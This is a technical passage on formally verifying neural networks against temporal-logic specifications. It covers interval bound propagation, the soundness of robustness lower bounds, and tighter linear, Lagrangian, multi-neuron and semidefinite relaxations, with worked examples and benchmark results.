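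A GRU's new state is a weighted average, (1 − g)s + gc, of the old state s and a candidate c, where g is the gate. Let g lie between 0.2 and 0.9, s between 0.5 and 1, and c between −0.2 and 0.4. The corner rule puts the first product between 0.05 and 0.8 and the second between −0.18 and 0.36. Adding them gives a new state between −0.13 and 1.16. The true maximum is 0.88, at g = 0.2. The rule's upper bound is higher because it bounds the two products separately, using g = 0.2 in the first and g = 0.9 in the second. The interval is still sound but wider than necessary.

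### Outputs that become later inputs

A network that generates a sentence takes its own earlier words as input, so output y_τ depends on the input x and on y₀, …, y_τ₋₁. Dathathri computes the bounds in the order the network generates the outputs. The box for x gives a box for y₀. The boxes for x and y₀ together form the input box for the next step, which gives a box for y₁, and so on until the last output is bounded.

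In a closed loop, a box of states goes through the controller to give a box of control values, and both boxes then go through the plant model to give the next box of states. The cleaning robot's plant is easy to bound. Adding a velocity to a position means adding their lower limits and adding their upper limits. If the robot has passed through a wall, the model moves it back to the edge of the room. This operation is non-decreasing, so it applies to each limit separately. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the same step-by-step procedure, with their verifier supplying the bounds for each step.

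### Boxes around words

A language model first converts each word to a vector, called an embedding, by looking it up in a table. Dathathri's embeddings have 32 entries. If several words may appear at some position of the opening, the limits of the box are the smallest and largest values of each entry over those words. For example, if three words are permitted and have the two-entry embeddings (0.2, 1.0), (0.5, −0.3) and (−0.1, 0.4), the first entry lies between −0.1 and 0.5 and the second between −0.3 and 1.0.

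The first word in his template can be "my", "your", "his", "her", "our" or "their", and other positions have their own lists. Seven boxes, one per position, cover all nearly 26 million openings. They also cover vectors that don't correspond to any word. A violation at one of those vectors wouldn't matter, but the verifier still has to rule it out.

This way of handling text is still in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, which includes a benchmark on screening messages to chatbots. The benchmark's designers reword each sentence in several ways, turn every version into a vector of 30 numbers and find the smallest box that contains these vectors. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Xie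 and Alanwar draw a box around each word of a film review and up to eight of its synonyms.

### Choosing the next word

At each step, the language model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding picks the word with the highest score, an operation called argmax. One can write the choice as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the chosen word and 0 for all others. Given limits on the scores, the limits on this vector are simple:

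- The upper limit for word i is 0 if some other word's lowest score is above word i's highest score, because word i can then never win. Otherwise it is 1.
- The lower limit for word i is 1 if word i's lowest score is at least as high as every other word's highest score, because word i then always wins. Otherwise it is 0.

Dathathri's version of the second rule allows ties, so the lower limit of 1 can be wrong if the software picks another word when scores tie. Requiring a strictly higher score avoids this.

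Argmax is unsuitable for training, which adjusts the network's weights by following gradients. A slight change in the scores usually leaves the winner unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for improvement. During training, Dathathri therefore uses the softmax function, which gives word i the share

exp(pᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/T),

where pᵢ is its score and T is a positive number called the temperature. As T approaches 0, the shares approach the one-hot vector (unless there is a tie).

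The share of word i rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises. Its upper limit therefore comes from word i's highest score and everyone else's lowest, and its lower limit from the reverse. With lower and upper limits pₗ and pᵤ and T = 1, the upper limit for word i is

exp(pᵤ,ᵢ) / (exp(pᵤ,ᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(pₗ,ⱼ)).

Dathathri computes the sum over all words once and then corrects it for each word i, which avoids a separate sum for every word.

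The table shows the limits for a vocabulary of three words.

| Word | Score | Softmax, T = 1 | Softmax, T = 0.1 | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "my" | 2 to 3 | 0.33 to 0.91 | 0.01 to 1.00 | 0 to 1 |
| "the" | 0 to 1 | 0.03 to 0.24 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0 to 0 |
| "and" | 0 to 2.5 | 0.04 to 0.59 | 0.00 to 0.99 | 0 to 1 |

"The" cannot have the highest score, because its score is at most 1 and the score of "my" is always above that. Either of the other two words can. At T = 0.1, the softmax limits are already close to those for argmax.

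Evaluation uses argmax because the finished model does. A certificate computed with softmax would apply to a slightly different network, which feeds blends of words back into itself instead of single words.

The robot's controller in Dathathri's experiments makes the same kind of choice, among four moves that are each 5 units long and parallel to a wall. If the score limits allow both a move right and a move up, the velocity lies between 0 and 5 in both directions. The box for the next position then includes standing still and moving diagonally, though the robot can do neither.

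### From atoms to the formula

Once every output has limits, the verifier needs a lower bound Ω(q, t) for each atom q(s) ≥ 0 at each step t. If the atom compares two scores, such as y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0, the verifier can subtract the upper limit of y₂ from the lower limit of y₁. Gowal and colleagues get a tighter bound by merging the subtraction with the network's last affine layer. Suppose that layer computes y₁ = h + 0.5 and y₂ = h from a hidden value h between 0 and 1. Using separate limits, the lower bound on y₁ − y₂ is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Merging the two steps gives y₁ − y₂ = 0.5 for every h, so the lower bound is 0.5.

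Atoms can be nonlinear. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) gives the example of staying outside a circle, where the atom sums the squares of the coordinates and subtracts a constant. The lower limit of a squared coordinate is 0 if the coordinate's range includes 0, and otherwise the smaller of the two squared endpoints.

Dathathri then defines ω in the same way as the robustness value, with atom bounds in place of atom values:

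| Formula | Lower bound at step t |
|---|---|
| q(s) ≥ 0 | Ω(q, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ω(φ, t) and ω(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ω(φ, t) and ω(ψ, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the minimum of ω(φ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | the maximum of ω(φ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the maximum, over t′ from t+a to t+b, of min( ω(ψ, t′), the minimum of ω(φ, t″) over t″ from t to t′ ) |

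This is possible because negation normal form confines "not" to the atoms, so lower bounds on the atoms are enough. Otherwise, a lower bound on "not φ" would require an upper bound on φ, because negation reverses the sign.

Baird and colleagues instead carry both ends of the interval through the formula, which lets them negate any part of it. Their method judges the formula true if the whole interval is at or above zero, false if the whole interval is below zero, and undefined otherwise. A false verdict means that every signal in the box violates the formula. *pacSTL* (2025) applies these interval semantics to signals whose limits come from data-driven reachability analysis.

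### Why ω is never too high

Dathathri's soundness result says that, for every input x in S and every step t,

ω(φ, t) ≤ ρ(φ, f(x), t).

The proof is by induction on the formula. It starts from the atoms and shows that each operator preserves the inequality.

For an atom, the inequality holds because Ω(q, t) is a lower bound on q for all inputs in S.

For "and", suppose ω(φ, t) and ω(ψ, t) are each no larger than the corresponding robustness value. Then the smaller of the two bounds is no larger than the smaller of the two robustness values. "Always" works the same way, with one term for each time step in the window.

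For "or", write a(x) and b(x) for the robustness values of φ and ψ on the trace from x. The proof has to show that the larger of the two bounds is no larger than max(a(x), b(x)) for any x. This is where the max–min inequality comes in:

minₓ max(a(x), b(x)) ≥ max( minₓ a(x), minₓ b(x) ) ≥ max( ω(φ, t), ω(ψ, t) ).

The first step is the inequality from the discussion of which operators split, and the second uses the assumption that ω(φ, t) and ω(ψ, t) are valid bounds. The same argument covers "eventually". For "until", the proof applies the step for "and" at each arrival time t′, then the step for "or" across the arrival times. This completes the proof, so a formula with ω(φ, 0) ≥ 0 holds on all of S.

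The max–min inequality can be strict, so "or", "eventually" and "until" can make ω lower than the true minimum even when the bounds on their parts are exact. Baird and colleagues identify an exception, in which the formula has no negations and no atom decreases as the signal's values rise. The signal with every value at its lower limit is then the worst one for all the atoms at once, so the interval calculation gives the exact minimum over the box of signals. The network may still be unable to produce that signal.

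### Two calculations

Take the formula G[0,1] F[0,2] (q ≥ 0), and suppose that the network's limits give these lower bounds on the atom:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ω(q, t) | −1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The inner "eventually" has the lower bound max(−1, 0.4, −0.2) = 0.4 at step 0 and max(0.4, −0.2, 0.3) = 0.4 at step 1. The outer "always" takes the minimum of the two, so ω = 0.4 and the formula holds for every input in S. The negative bounds at steps 0 and 2 don't lower ω because both windows contain step 1, where the atom is positive for every input.

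If the bound at step 1 were −0.1 instead, the two inner values would be −0.1 and 0.3, and ω would be −0.1, so the verifier would have to return "unknown". Some inputs might satisfy the atom at step 0 and the rest at step 2, but the atom bounds alone cannot show this.

The rule against repeating common words works out neatly too. In negation normal form, it says that for each of the 100 common words i and each pair of consecutive steps, some other word scores higher than word i (by at least δ) at one of the two steps. At a single step, the lower bound for this condition is

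the largest lower limit among the other words' scores − the upper limit of word i's score − δ.

The bound for a pair of steps is the larger of the two results, and ω is the smallest such bound over all words and all pairs. The score limits therefore verify the rule only if, for each common word and each pair of consecutive steps, they exclude the word from at least one of the two steps, and that step is the same for all 26 million openings.

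### Why the cost does not depend on the number of inputs

In a large network, nearly all the computing time goes into multiplying vectors by weight matrices. An ordinary forward pass does one such multiplication per layer, while interval bound propagation does two, one for the midpoint and one for the radius. Working directly with lower and upper limits would take four, which is why Gowal and colleagues switch to midpoints and radii for affine layers and back to limits for the activation functions. The corner products, the softmax sums and the minima and maxima in the formula take little time by comparison, so the whole calculation takes about as long as two forward passes.

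This calculation uses only the limits of the input set. A box around 26 million openings has the same number of limits as a box around two, so it takes the same time to process. Trying the openings one at a time would take nearly 26 million passes. In Dathathri's language experiment, the interval check took under 0.4 seconds and the exhaustive search took more than 50 minutes. Allowing more words at each position would multiply the number of openings, but the interval method would only need to compare a few more embeddings when drawing the boxes.

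The two passes are for a single box, and each pass runs the network over the whole trace, so a longer horizon takes more computation with both methods. To verify the robot, Dathathri divides the region around each cell's centre into 100 smaller boxes, which makes 2,500 separate calculations for the 25 cells. A verifier can use smaller boxes to get tighter bounds, but the verification then takes longer.

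### What current verifiers do with it

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, observe that interval propagation extends easily to any network that can be written as a graph of basic operations, but that its bounds can be very loose. Most leading verifiers now use tighter bounds. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, bounds a network's output by linear functions of the input instead of constants, and Li and colleagues report that this gives much tighter results.

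One entrant, Agate, relied on plain interval propagation. It split the input set into smaller and smaller boxes until the bounds were good enough, while also searching for counterexamples. It came last of thirteen tools, but this is weak evidence against the method because the developer described the tool as unfinished and attributed part of the poor result to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

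The rules for combining bounds have stayed in use more than the intervals themselves. α,β-CROWN rewrites a specification as an "and" of "or" clauses. It must prove every clause, as in the rule for "and". It proves a clause on a piece of the input set once one part of the clause has a positive lower bound there, which is the rule for "or" in the definition of ω. Because α,β-CROWN can split the input set, different pieces can rely on different parts of a clause.

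Intervals are also useful inside other methods. CROWN-IBP, one of the methods Xie and Alanwar test, uses intervals for the intermediate layers and linear bounds for the final result. Interval propagation is also common in training, and several networks in the 2026 competition were trained with methods that use it.

Interval bounds have attracted new interest for recurrent networks because they take little computation per step. Verifiers for sequence models usually unroll the network over an input of fixed length, so longer inputs take more computation. Xie and Alanwar show that for some recent architectures, including Mamba, interval bounds can cover any number of repetitions of a passage with the same amount of computation. This works because these networks multiply each entry of their state by a factor between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the state itself. In a GRU or an LSTM the gates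 do depend on the state, and in the ordinary trained networks that Xie and Alanwar tested, the boxes became too wide to be useful after a few dozen words.

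## What do interval bounds lose, and what do tighter relaxations recover?

Interval bounds are quick to compute because they keep only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity and discard all relations between quantities. Discarding these relations can put the certified lower bound ω below the true minimum in two ways. The limits on the network's outputs may be wider than necessary, and the rules for the formula may lose precision even when those limits are exact. Tightening the output limits does not remove the loss from the formula's rules, so that loss needs a separate remedy.

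### Quantities that share an input

For x between −1 and 1, the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, so its largest output is 1. Interval bound propagation bounds each ReLU between 0 and 1, and therefore their sum between 0 and 2. An output of 2 would need x = 1 in one ReLU and x = −1 in the other. The bound is loose because interval propagation ignores the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x, which is called dependency loss. If the requirement is 1.5 − y ≥ 0, the true minimum of the left side is 0.5, but the interval lower bound is −0.5, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

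In a closed loop, dependency loss can grow at every step. Suppose a controller sees the position p and outputs the velocity −0.5p, which the plant adds to the position. The position then halves at each step. If p starts between −1 and 1, the velocity lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so interval arithmetic puts the next position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the interval bounds are about ±58, while the true position is within 0.001 of zero.

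Exact bounds for each single step don't always prevent this. For example, a plant might rotate a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees per step, which returns every state to its starting point after eight steps. If the starting states fill an upright square, the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. A verifier that draws a new box after each step has one 16 times as wide as the original square after eight steps.

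### One time step for every input

In the earlier two-step example, with y₀ = x + 0.5 and y₁ = 0.5 − x for x in [−1, 1], interval bounds lose precision in the formula. Interval propagation finds the exact limits of both outputs, −0.5 and 1.5, but the rule for "eventually" gives ω = −0.5 instead of the true minimum of 0.5.

A non-negative ω requires one time step that works for all inputs, although the formula allows a different step for each input. If some of the robot's starting positions lead to a charger at step 2 and the others at step 3, every run may reach a charger in time, yet neither step has a non-negative lower bound. In G[0,T] F[0,3] c, the successful step can change with the outer step t, but not with the input. The bounds for "or" and "until" have the same limitation, with "until" needing a common arrival step.

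For some problems this is the right answer. Baird and colleagues designed interval STL for signals and atom functions that are uncertain within known limits. For a formula in negation normal form, the lower end of their interval is calculated in the same way as ω. In the two-step example their interval would run from −0.5 to 1.5. If y₀ and y₁ were measurements that could vary independently, both could be −0.5 at once and the lower end would be correct. The network cannot produce that combination, but its output limits do not exclude it. Tighter limits on the atoms can be used in the same interval rules and reduce dependency loss, but they cannot help in this example, where the limits are already exact.

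### Recovering the two-step example

The remedy is to keep both outputs in one problem. The linear program introduced earlier, "minimise r subject to r ≥ y₀ and r ≥ y₁", gives the correct value of 0.5. The same result follows from the fact that a weighted average of two numbers is never more than the larger one. With weight λ on y₀ and 1 − λ on y₁,

max(y₀, y₁) ≥ λy₀ + (1 − λ)y₁ = 0.5 + (2λ − 1)x.

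The smallest value of the right side over [−1, 1] is 0.5 − |2λ − 1|. If all the weight is on one time step, this is −0.5, the same as the interval bound. If the weights are equal, x cancels and the bound is 0.5.

A network verifier can find these weights without a linear-programming solver. Since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), the "eventually" amounts to one more ReLU at the end of the network. For any α between 0 and 1, ReLU(u) ≥ αu: if u is positive, αu is at most u, and if u is negative, αu is at most 0. Therefore

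max(y₀, y₁) ≥ y₁ + α(y₀ − y₁) = αy₀ + (1 − α)y₁,

so the slope α of the line under the ReLU plays the role of the weight λ.

| Slope α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear lower bound on ρ | 0.5 − x | 0.5 − 0.5x | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5x | 0.5 + x |
| Its minimum over [−1, 1] | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Any slope from 0.25 to 0.75 proves the formula. Current tools can do this calculation. Li and colleagues list maximum and minimum among the operations that α,β-CROWN supports. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) rewrites logical formulas as a single condition, f(x) > 0, and uses the same verifier to bound f(x).

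### The triangle relaxation

Lines can also replace the ReLUs inside the network. Suppose a ReLU has input z, with limits l < 0 < u, and output a. The triangle relaxation, which Ehlers proposed in 2017, replaces the equation a = max(z, 0) with three inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These describe the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is linear on that range and needs no relaxation.

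In the |x| network, the upper edges of the two triangles are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to 1 for every x, so the relaxation recovers the true maximum.

Relaxing every ReLU in this way makes the constraints linear, so the verification problem for a linear requirement is a linear program. Because general-purpose solvers are slow on large networks, most verifiers use just one line below each ReLU and one above it, which they can combine by substitution.

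### Backward linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, starts from the expression that needs a lower bound and works back towards the input. Li and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Replace each ReLU in the expression with a line. If its coefficient is positive, use the lower line αz. If its coefficient is negative, use the upper line, because a larger output makes the expression smaller.
2. Replace each z with the weighted sum that defines it. The result is a linear expression in the outputs of the layer before.
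3. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Minimise the resulting linear function over S. If S is a box, this means taking the lower limit of each input with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of each input with a negative one.

For the requirement 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) ≥ 0, both coefficients are negative, so both upper lines apply:

1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (1 − x)/2 = 0.5.

The two occurrences of x cancel because the procedure combines them before substituting numbers, whereas interval propagation substitutes numbers at the start and so prevents any cancellation.

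One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. But the lines depend on the limits l and u of each ReLU's input. According to Li and colleagues, the tightest way to get these limits is to run the same procedure on the part of the network that leads to that ReLU. A deep network or a long trace therefore needs many passes.

CROWN picks the slopes of the lower lines by a rule of thumb. α-CROWN (2021) adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point. In the two-step example, a rule that allowed only the slopes 0 and 1 would never give a bound above −0.5, while gradient ascent from α = 0.2 would move towards 0.5.

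Linear bounds also exist for the products in gated networks. In the GRU example above, the new state was (1 − g)s + gc, with g between 0.2 and 0.9, s between 0.5 and 1, and c between −0.2 and 0.4. Intervals gave an upper limit of 1.16, though the true maximum is 0.88. The McCormick envelopes that Li and colleagues use for products come from multiplying two factors that cannot be negative. From (1 − s)((1 − g) − 0.1) ≥ 0 and (0.4 − c)(g − 0.2) ≥ 0 it follows that

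(1 − g)s ≤ (1 − g) + 0.1s − 0.1 and gc ≤ 0.4g + 0.2c − 0.08.

Adding these gives an upper bound of 0.82 − 0.6g + 0.1s + 0.2c on the new state. Its largest value is 0.88, at g = 0.2, s = 1 and c = 0.4. The two products now share one g, and the bound is exact.

For a closed loop, a verifier can carry the linear expressions across time steps instead of drawing a new box after each one. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) represents the possible states at each step as a constant, a linear function of the starting state and an interval for the remaining error. In the rotation example, the linear part would rotate and the error interval would stay at zero. Shen and Chou used CROWN for the neural components and bounded the motion of systems with up to 72 dimensions. With nonlinear dynamics, the error interval can still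 grow over a long horizon.

### Multipliers on the network's equations

In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues instead used a Lagrangian relaxation. They replaced each equation connecting the layers with a term in the objective, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier.

For the two-step example, let x, y₀ and y₁ vary freely within their intervals, and minimise

max(y₀, y₁) + μ₀(x + 0.5 − y₀) + μ₁(0.5 − x − y₁).

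On a real trace both brackets are zero, so the expression equals ρ. The minimisation covers all real traces and many impossible combinations as well, so its result is never above the true minimum, whatever the multipliers are. If both multipliers equal μ, the terms in x cancel and the expression becomes

max(y₀, y₁) − μ(y₀ + y₁) + μ.

| Multipliers (μ₀, μ₁) | (0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.75) |
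|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on ρ | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With zero multipliers, the equations have no effect and the result is the interval bound. The best multipliers are (0.5, 0.5), the same weights on y₀ and y₁ as in the averaging argument. They also measure how sensitive the minimum is to each equation. If y₁ were 0.1 higher for every input, the true minimum would rise by half that, from 0.5 to 0.55.

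In a full network, every weighted sum and every activation function gets its own multiplier. These multipliers replace the equations linking the neurons, so each neuron's value appears in a separate term and the solver can minimise over each one individually. Dvijotham and colleagues give the minimum in closed form for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling. The method works for any input set over which a linear function is easy to optimise, such as "all images that differ from this one in at most k pixels".

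The solver then changes the multipliers to raise the bound. The bound is a concave function of the multipliers, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. The solver can also stop early. In the example, stopping at (0.25, 0.25) would give a bound of 0, which already proves the formula.

### Requirements that are not linear

The methods above are simplest when the quantity to bound is a linear function of the network's outputs. Qin and colleagues consider nonlinear specifications F(x, y) ≤ 0, where x is the network's input and y its output. They require these specifications to be convex-relaxable, meaning that, given limits on x and y, a computer can efficiently construct a convex set containing every triple (x, y, F(x, y)). The verifier then maximises the third entry over the triples in this set whose x and y also satisfy the constraints of the relaxed network. If the maximum is below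 zero, the specification holds.

One of their specifications limits how serious a classifier's mistakes may be, so that taking a hamster for a mouse counts less than taking it for a truck. If dⱼ is the seriousness of choosing label j, and the label's probability is the softmax exp(yⱼ)/Σₖ exp(yₖ), the requirement that the expected seriousness is at most ε becomes, after multiplying by the denominator,

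Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)(dⱼ − ε) ≤ 0.

The exponential function curves upwards, so between the limits of yⱼ it lies below the straight line joining its values at those limits. Qin and colleagues replace exp(yⱼ) with a variable that can take any value between the curve and this line. The specification is linear in these new variables.

For an STL formula, F is −ρ. If the formula contains only "or" and "eventually" above linear atoms, ρ is a maximum of linear functions, which is convex, so relaxing the formula loses nothing. This is why the linear program solved the two-step example exactly. A minimum underneath a maximum, as in F[0,10] G[0,3] c, is not convex, so the convex set has to include values of ρ below its true values, and the relaxation loses some precision again.

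### Why one neuron at a time is not enough

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that many seemingly different methods can't give tighter bounds than the best convex relaxation that treats each activation separately. For ReLU networks, this relaxation is the linear program with triangles. CROWN and several related methods solve relaxations of this kind quickly but approximately. Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound from the Lagrangian method, which starts from the original equations, equals the optimum of the best such relaxation, given the same limits on each neuron. Dvijotham and colleagues had already found this equality for ReLUs.

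Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs exactly to measure how much the faster methods lose, which took more than 22 CPU-years. For each image, they computed the largest perturbation that the relaxation could certify as harmless. These perturbations were only slightly larger than those a fast method certified. The smallest perturbations with which an attack changed the label were 1.5 to 5 times larger than those the relaxation certified. Weak attacks could explain part of this gap, but the relaxation also certified fewer images than exact verification did.

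A network with two ReLUs shows what is missing. Let a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum of a + b is 2. Intervals allow each ReLU to reach 2, so they give 4. The triangles give

a + b ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2,

which can be as large as 3. The triangles allow a = b = 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the real values are both 1.

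A verifier can get past this limit while still relaxing one neuron at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this by relaxing each neuron in terms of the individual inputs to its weighted sum. In the example, x₁ ≤ 1 implies a ≤ 1 + x₂ and b ≤ 1 − x₂, so a + b ≤ 2.

The limit also affects how a verifier should treat formulas, because encoding an outermost "and" or "always" with ReLUs can give a worse lower bound than the interval rule. Since min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a), a lower bound on "and" needs the triangle's upper edge. If a and b both range from 0 to 1, this gives min(a, b) ≥ (a + b − 1)/2, which can be as low as −0.5. The interval rule takes the smaller of the two lower limits, which gives the correct answer of 0. The ReLU encoding does improve the bound for "or" in the two-step example.

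### Bounds on several neurons at once

A multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities that involve several activations, such as a + b ≤ 2 in the example above. The number of possible inequalities grows quickly with the number of neurons involved. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) consider 4 combinations of signs for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. They therefore compute multi-neuron bounds only for two or three neurons that seem to cause the most imprecision, and use single-neuron bounds for the rest.

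In one worked example, a small network's output must never be negative. DeepPoly, a single-neuron method closely related to CROWN, gives a lower bound of −0.15. Using inequalities that jointly constrain two ReLUs in the same layer raises the bound to 0.1, which proves the requirement.

They then tested the approach in the verifier Marabou on 344 questions about whether small changes to a handwritten digit could shift a network's output by more than a set amount. The networks were small and fully connected. Each method supplied the initial bounds, and Marabou then searched for an exact answer for up to 235 minutes.

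| Initial bounds | Piecewise-linear networks (272 questions) | Other networks (72 questions) | All 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 174 | 28 | 202 |
| Multi-neuron bounds for selected neurons | 245 | 56 | 301 |
| Multi-neuron bounds for nearly all neurons | 40 | 54 | 94 |

The version that computed bounds for nearly all neurons usually did worst because this took too long. But on one network with products and a softmax, it solved all 36 questions, compared with 29 for the selective version and 10 for DeepPoly. On easy questions, plain DeepPoly was often faster than the selective version because the extra bounds were unnecessary.

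*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) instead tightens the limits layer by layer, treating each hidden layer in turn as if it were the last. The incomplete version of its verifier solved more problems than PRIMA, an established multi-neuron verifier, and took 44.6% less time.

Even unlimited multi-neuron bounds within each layer don't always give the exact minimum. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, construct a network whose first ReLU layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not their midpoint (1, 1). The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, where u₁ and u₂ are the first layer's outputs. This sum is at least 1 for every pair the layer can produce, but 0 at (1, 1). Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), so a relaxation that handles the layers separately cannot give a lower bound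 above 0.

Mao and colleagues prove that this error can be arbitrarily large, and that relaxing any fixed number of layers together doesn't remove the problem. Splitting the input set into convex pieces avoids it. Another solution is to add suitable ReLUs to the network without changing the function it computes, which makes exact multi-neuron bounds possible. Adding neurons in this way cannot make single-neuron relaxations exact in general.

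### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation describes each ReLU by a product instead of a triangle. The equation a = max(z, 0) is equivalent to

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0.

The last condition is not linear, so the method replaces every product of two quantities with a new variable and collects these variables in a matrix. For real values, this matrix is positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted combination of the quantities can have a negative square. The relaxation keeps this property but no longer requires each entry to equal the product it stands for. For example, if U stands for u², U may be larger than u² but not smaller. The resulting problem is convex, and its matrix connects neurons that the triangle relaxation treats separately.

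These products also suit round input sets. If S is the set of all images within Euclidean distance R of a given image, the condition on x bounds a sum of squares, which is linear in the new variables. The smallest box around this ball has corners at distance √n·R from the given image, where n is the number of pixels. For a digit image with 784 pixels, this distance is 28R.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several relaxations on such sets, using a small network for handwritten digits and 200 images with R = 1. Attacks showed that no method could verify more than 54% of the images.

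| Method | Images verified | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 1.5% | 1.2 seconds |
| Linear program with triangles | 9% | 75 seconds |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% | 2.5 seconds |
| Full semidefinite relaxation | 53% | 0.3 hours |

The full semidefinite relaxation came close to the best possible result but took too long on the other eight networks in the test. Its matrix has about n² entries for n neurons, and solving time grows roughly as n³. According to Chiu and colleagues, such methods are impractical above about 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN uses the semidefinite problem only to improve the constant term in CROWN's linear bounds, which adds one parameter per layer. It ran on a network with 65,000 neurons.

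The networks in the 2025 tests were trained so that small changes in the input caused only small changes in the output. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that SDP-CROWN did much worse on networks without this training. A layer's weights turn and stretch the ball into a tilted ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN encloses this in a larger ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates. Their new version keeps the tilted shape and also optimises the slopes of the linear bounds. On one classifier of small colour photographs, it verified 39.5% of images in about 25 seconds each, compared with 9% in 8 seconds for SDP-CROWN and 0.5% in 2.5 seconds for α-CROWN. Attacks showed that at most 63.5% of the images could be verified.

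Others have tightened the semidefinite problem itself. *(DNN)²* (2026) writes a ReLU network in terms of quantities that are never negative, so their products cannot be negative either, and adds this as a constraint on the matrix. The bounds matched the exact minimum in 95% of the tests. (Hashemi and colleagues use semidefinite programming for another purpose, to limit how quickly the robustness value can change with the input.)

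### Tightness, cost and supported networks

| Relaxation | Tightness | Cost | Supported networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lowest, since all relations between quantities disappear | About two forward passes | Any network whose operations have interval rules |
| CROWN | Keeps linear relations; depends on the chosen slopes | A backward pass for each quantity that needs limits | Many operations, including products, softmax and sine |
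| α-CROWN | At least as tight as CROWN from the same starting slopes | Repeated backward passes | As for CROWN |
| Linear program with triangles | The best possible when each ReLU is relaxed separately from its input z | A linear program, slow for large networks | ReLU networks |
| Lagrangian | Equal to the linear program for ReLUs, if the solver finishes | Many cheap updates, with a valid bound after each | Feed-forward networks with most activation functions |
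| Multi-neuron | Can exceed the single-neuron limit | Rises quickly with the number and size of the groups | Mostly ReLU-like networks, with extensions to sigmoid and softmax |
| Semidefinite | Often close to exact | Roughly n³ for n neurons | Mostly ReLU networks with up to about 10,000 neurons |

The measurements behind this comparison come from image classifiers with a single output, not from STL formulas over traces. The earlier closed-loop example, with 3,900 ReLUs over thirteen steps, is below the practical limit for semidefinite methods. Doubling the horizon would make the semidefinite problem take about eight times as long to solve, while interval propagation would take only twice as long.

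## Can the formula itself be written as a neural network?

A robustness value comes from minima and maxima, and a ReLU network can compute both exactly. In the two-step example, one extra ReLU was enough to add an "eventually" to the end of the network. In 2023, Hashemi and colleagues extended the idea with STL2NN, which turns any STL formula with finite time limits and linear atoms into a ReLU network that takes a trace as input and outputs its robustness value. The formula determines all the weights, so the network needs no training. A verifier that can bound a network's output can then check STL formulas without special rules for temporal operators.

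### Minimum and maximum from four ReLUs

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them, and the larger is half their sum plus half the distance:

min(x, y) = (x + y)/2 − |x − y|/2 and max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2.

ReLUs can supply both parts, since ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u and ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) = |u|. Hashemi and colleagues therefore use four ReLUs and add up their outputs with these weights:

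| Input to the ReLU | Weight for min | Weight for max |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −x − y | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x − y | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| y − x | −0.5 | 0.5 |

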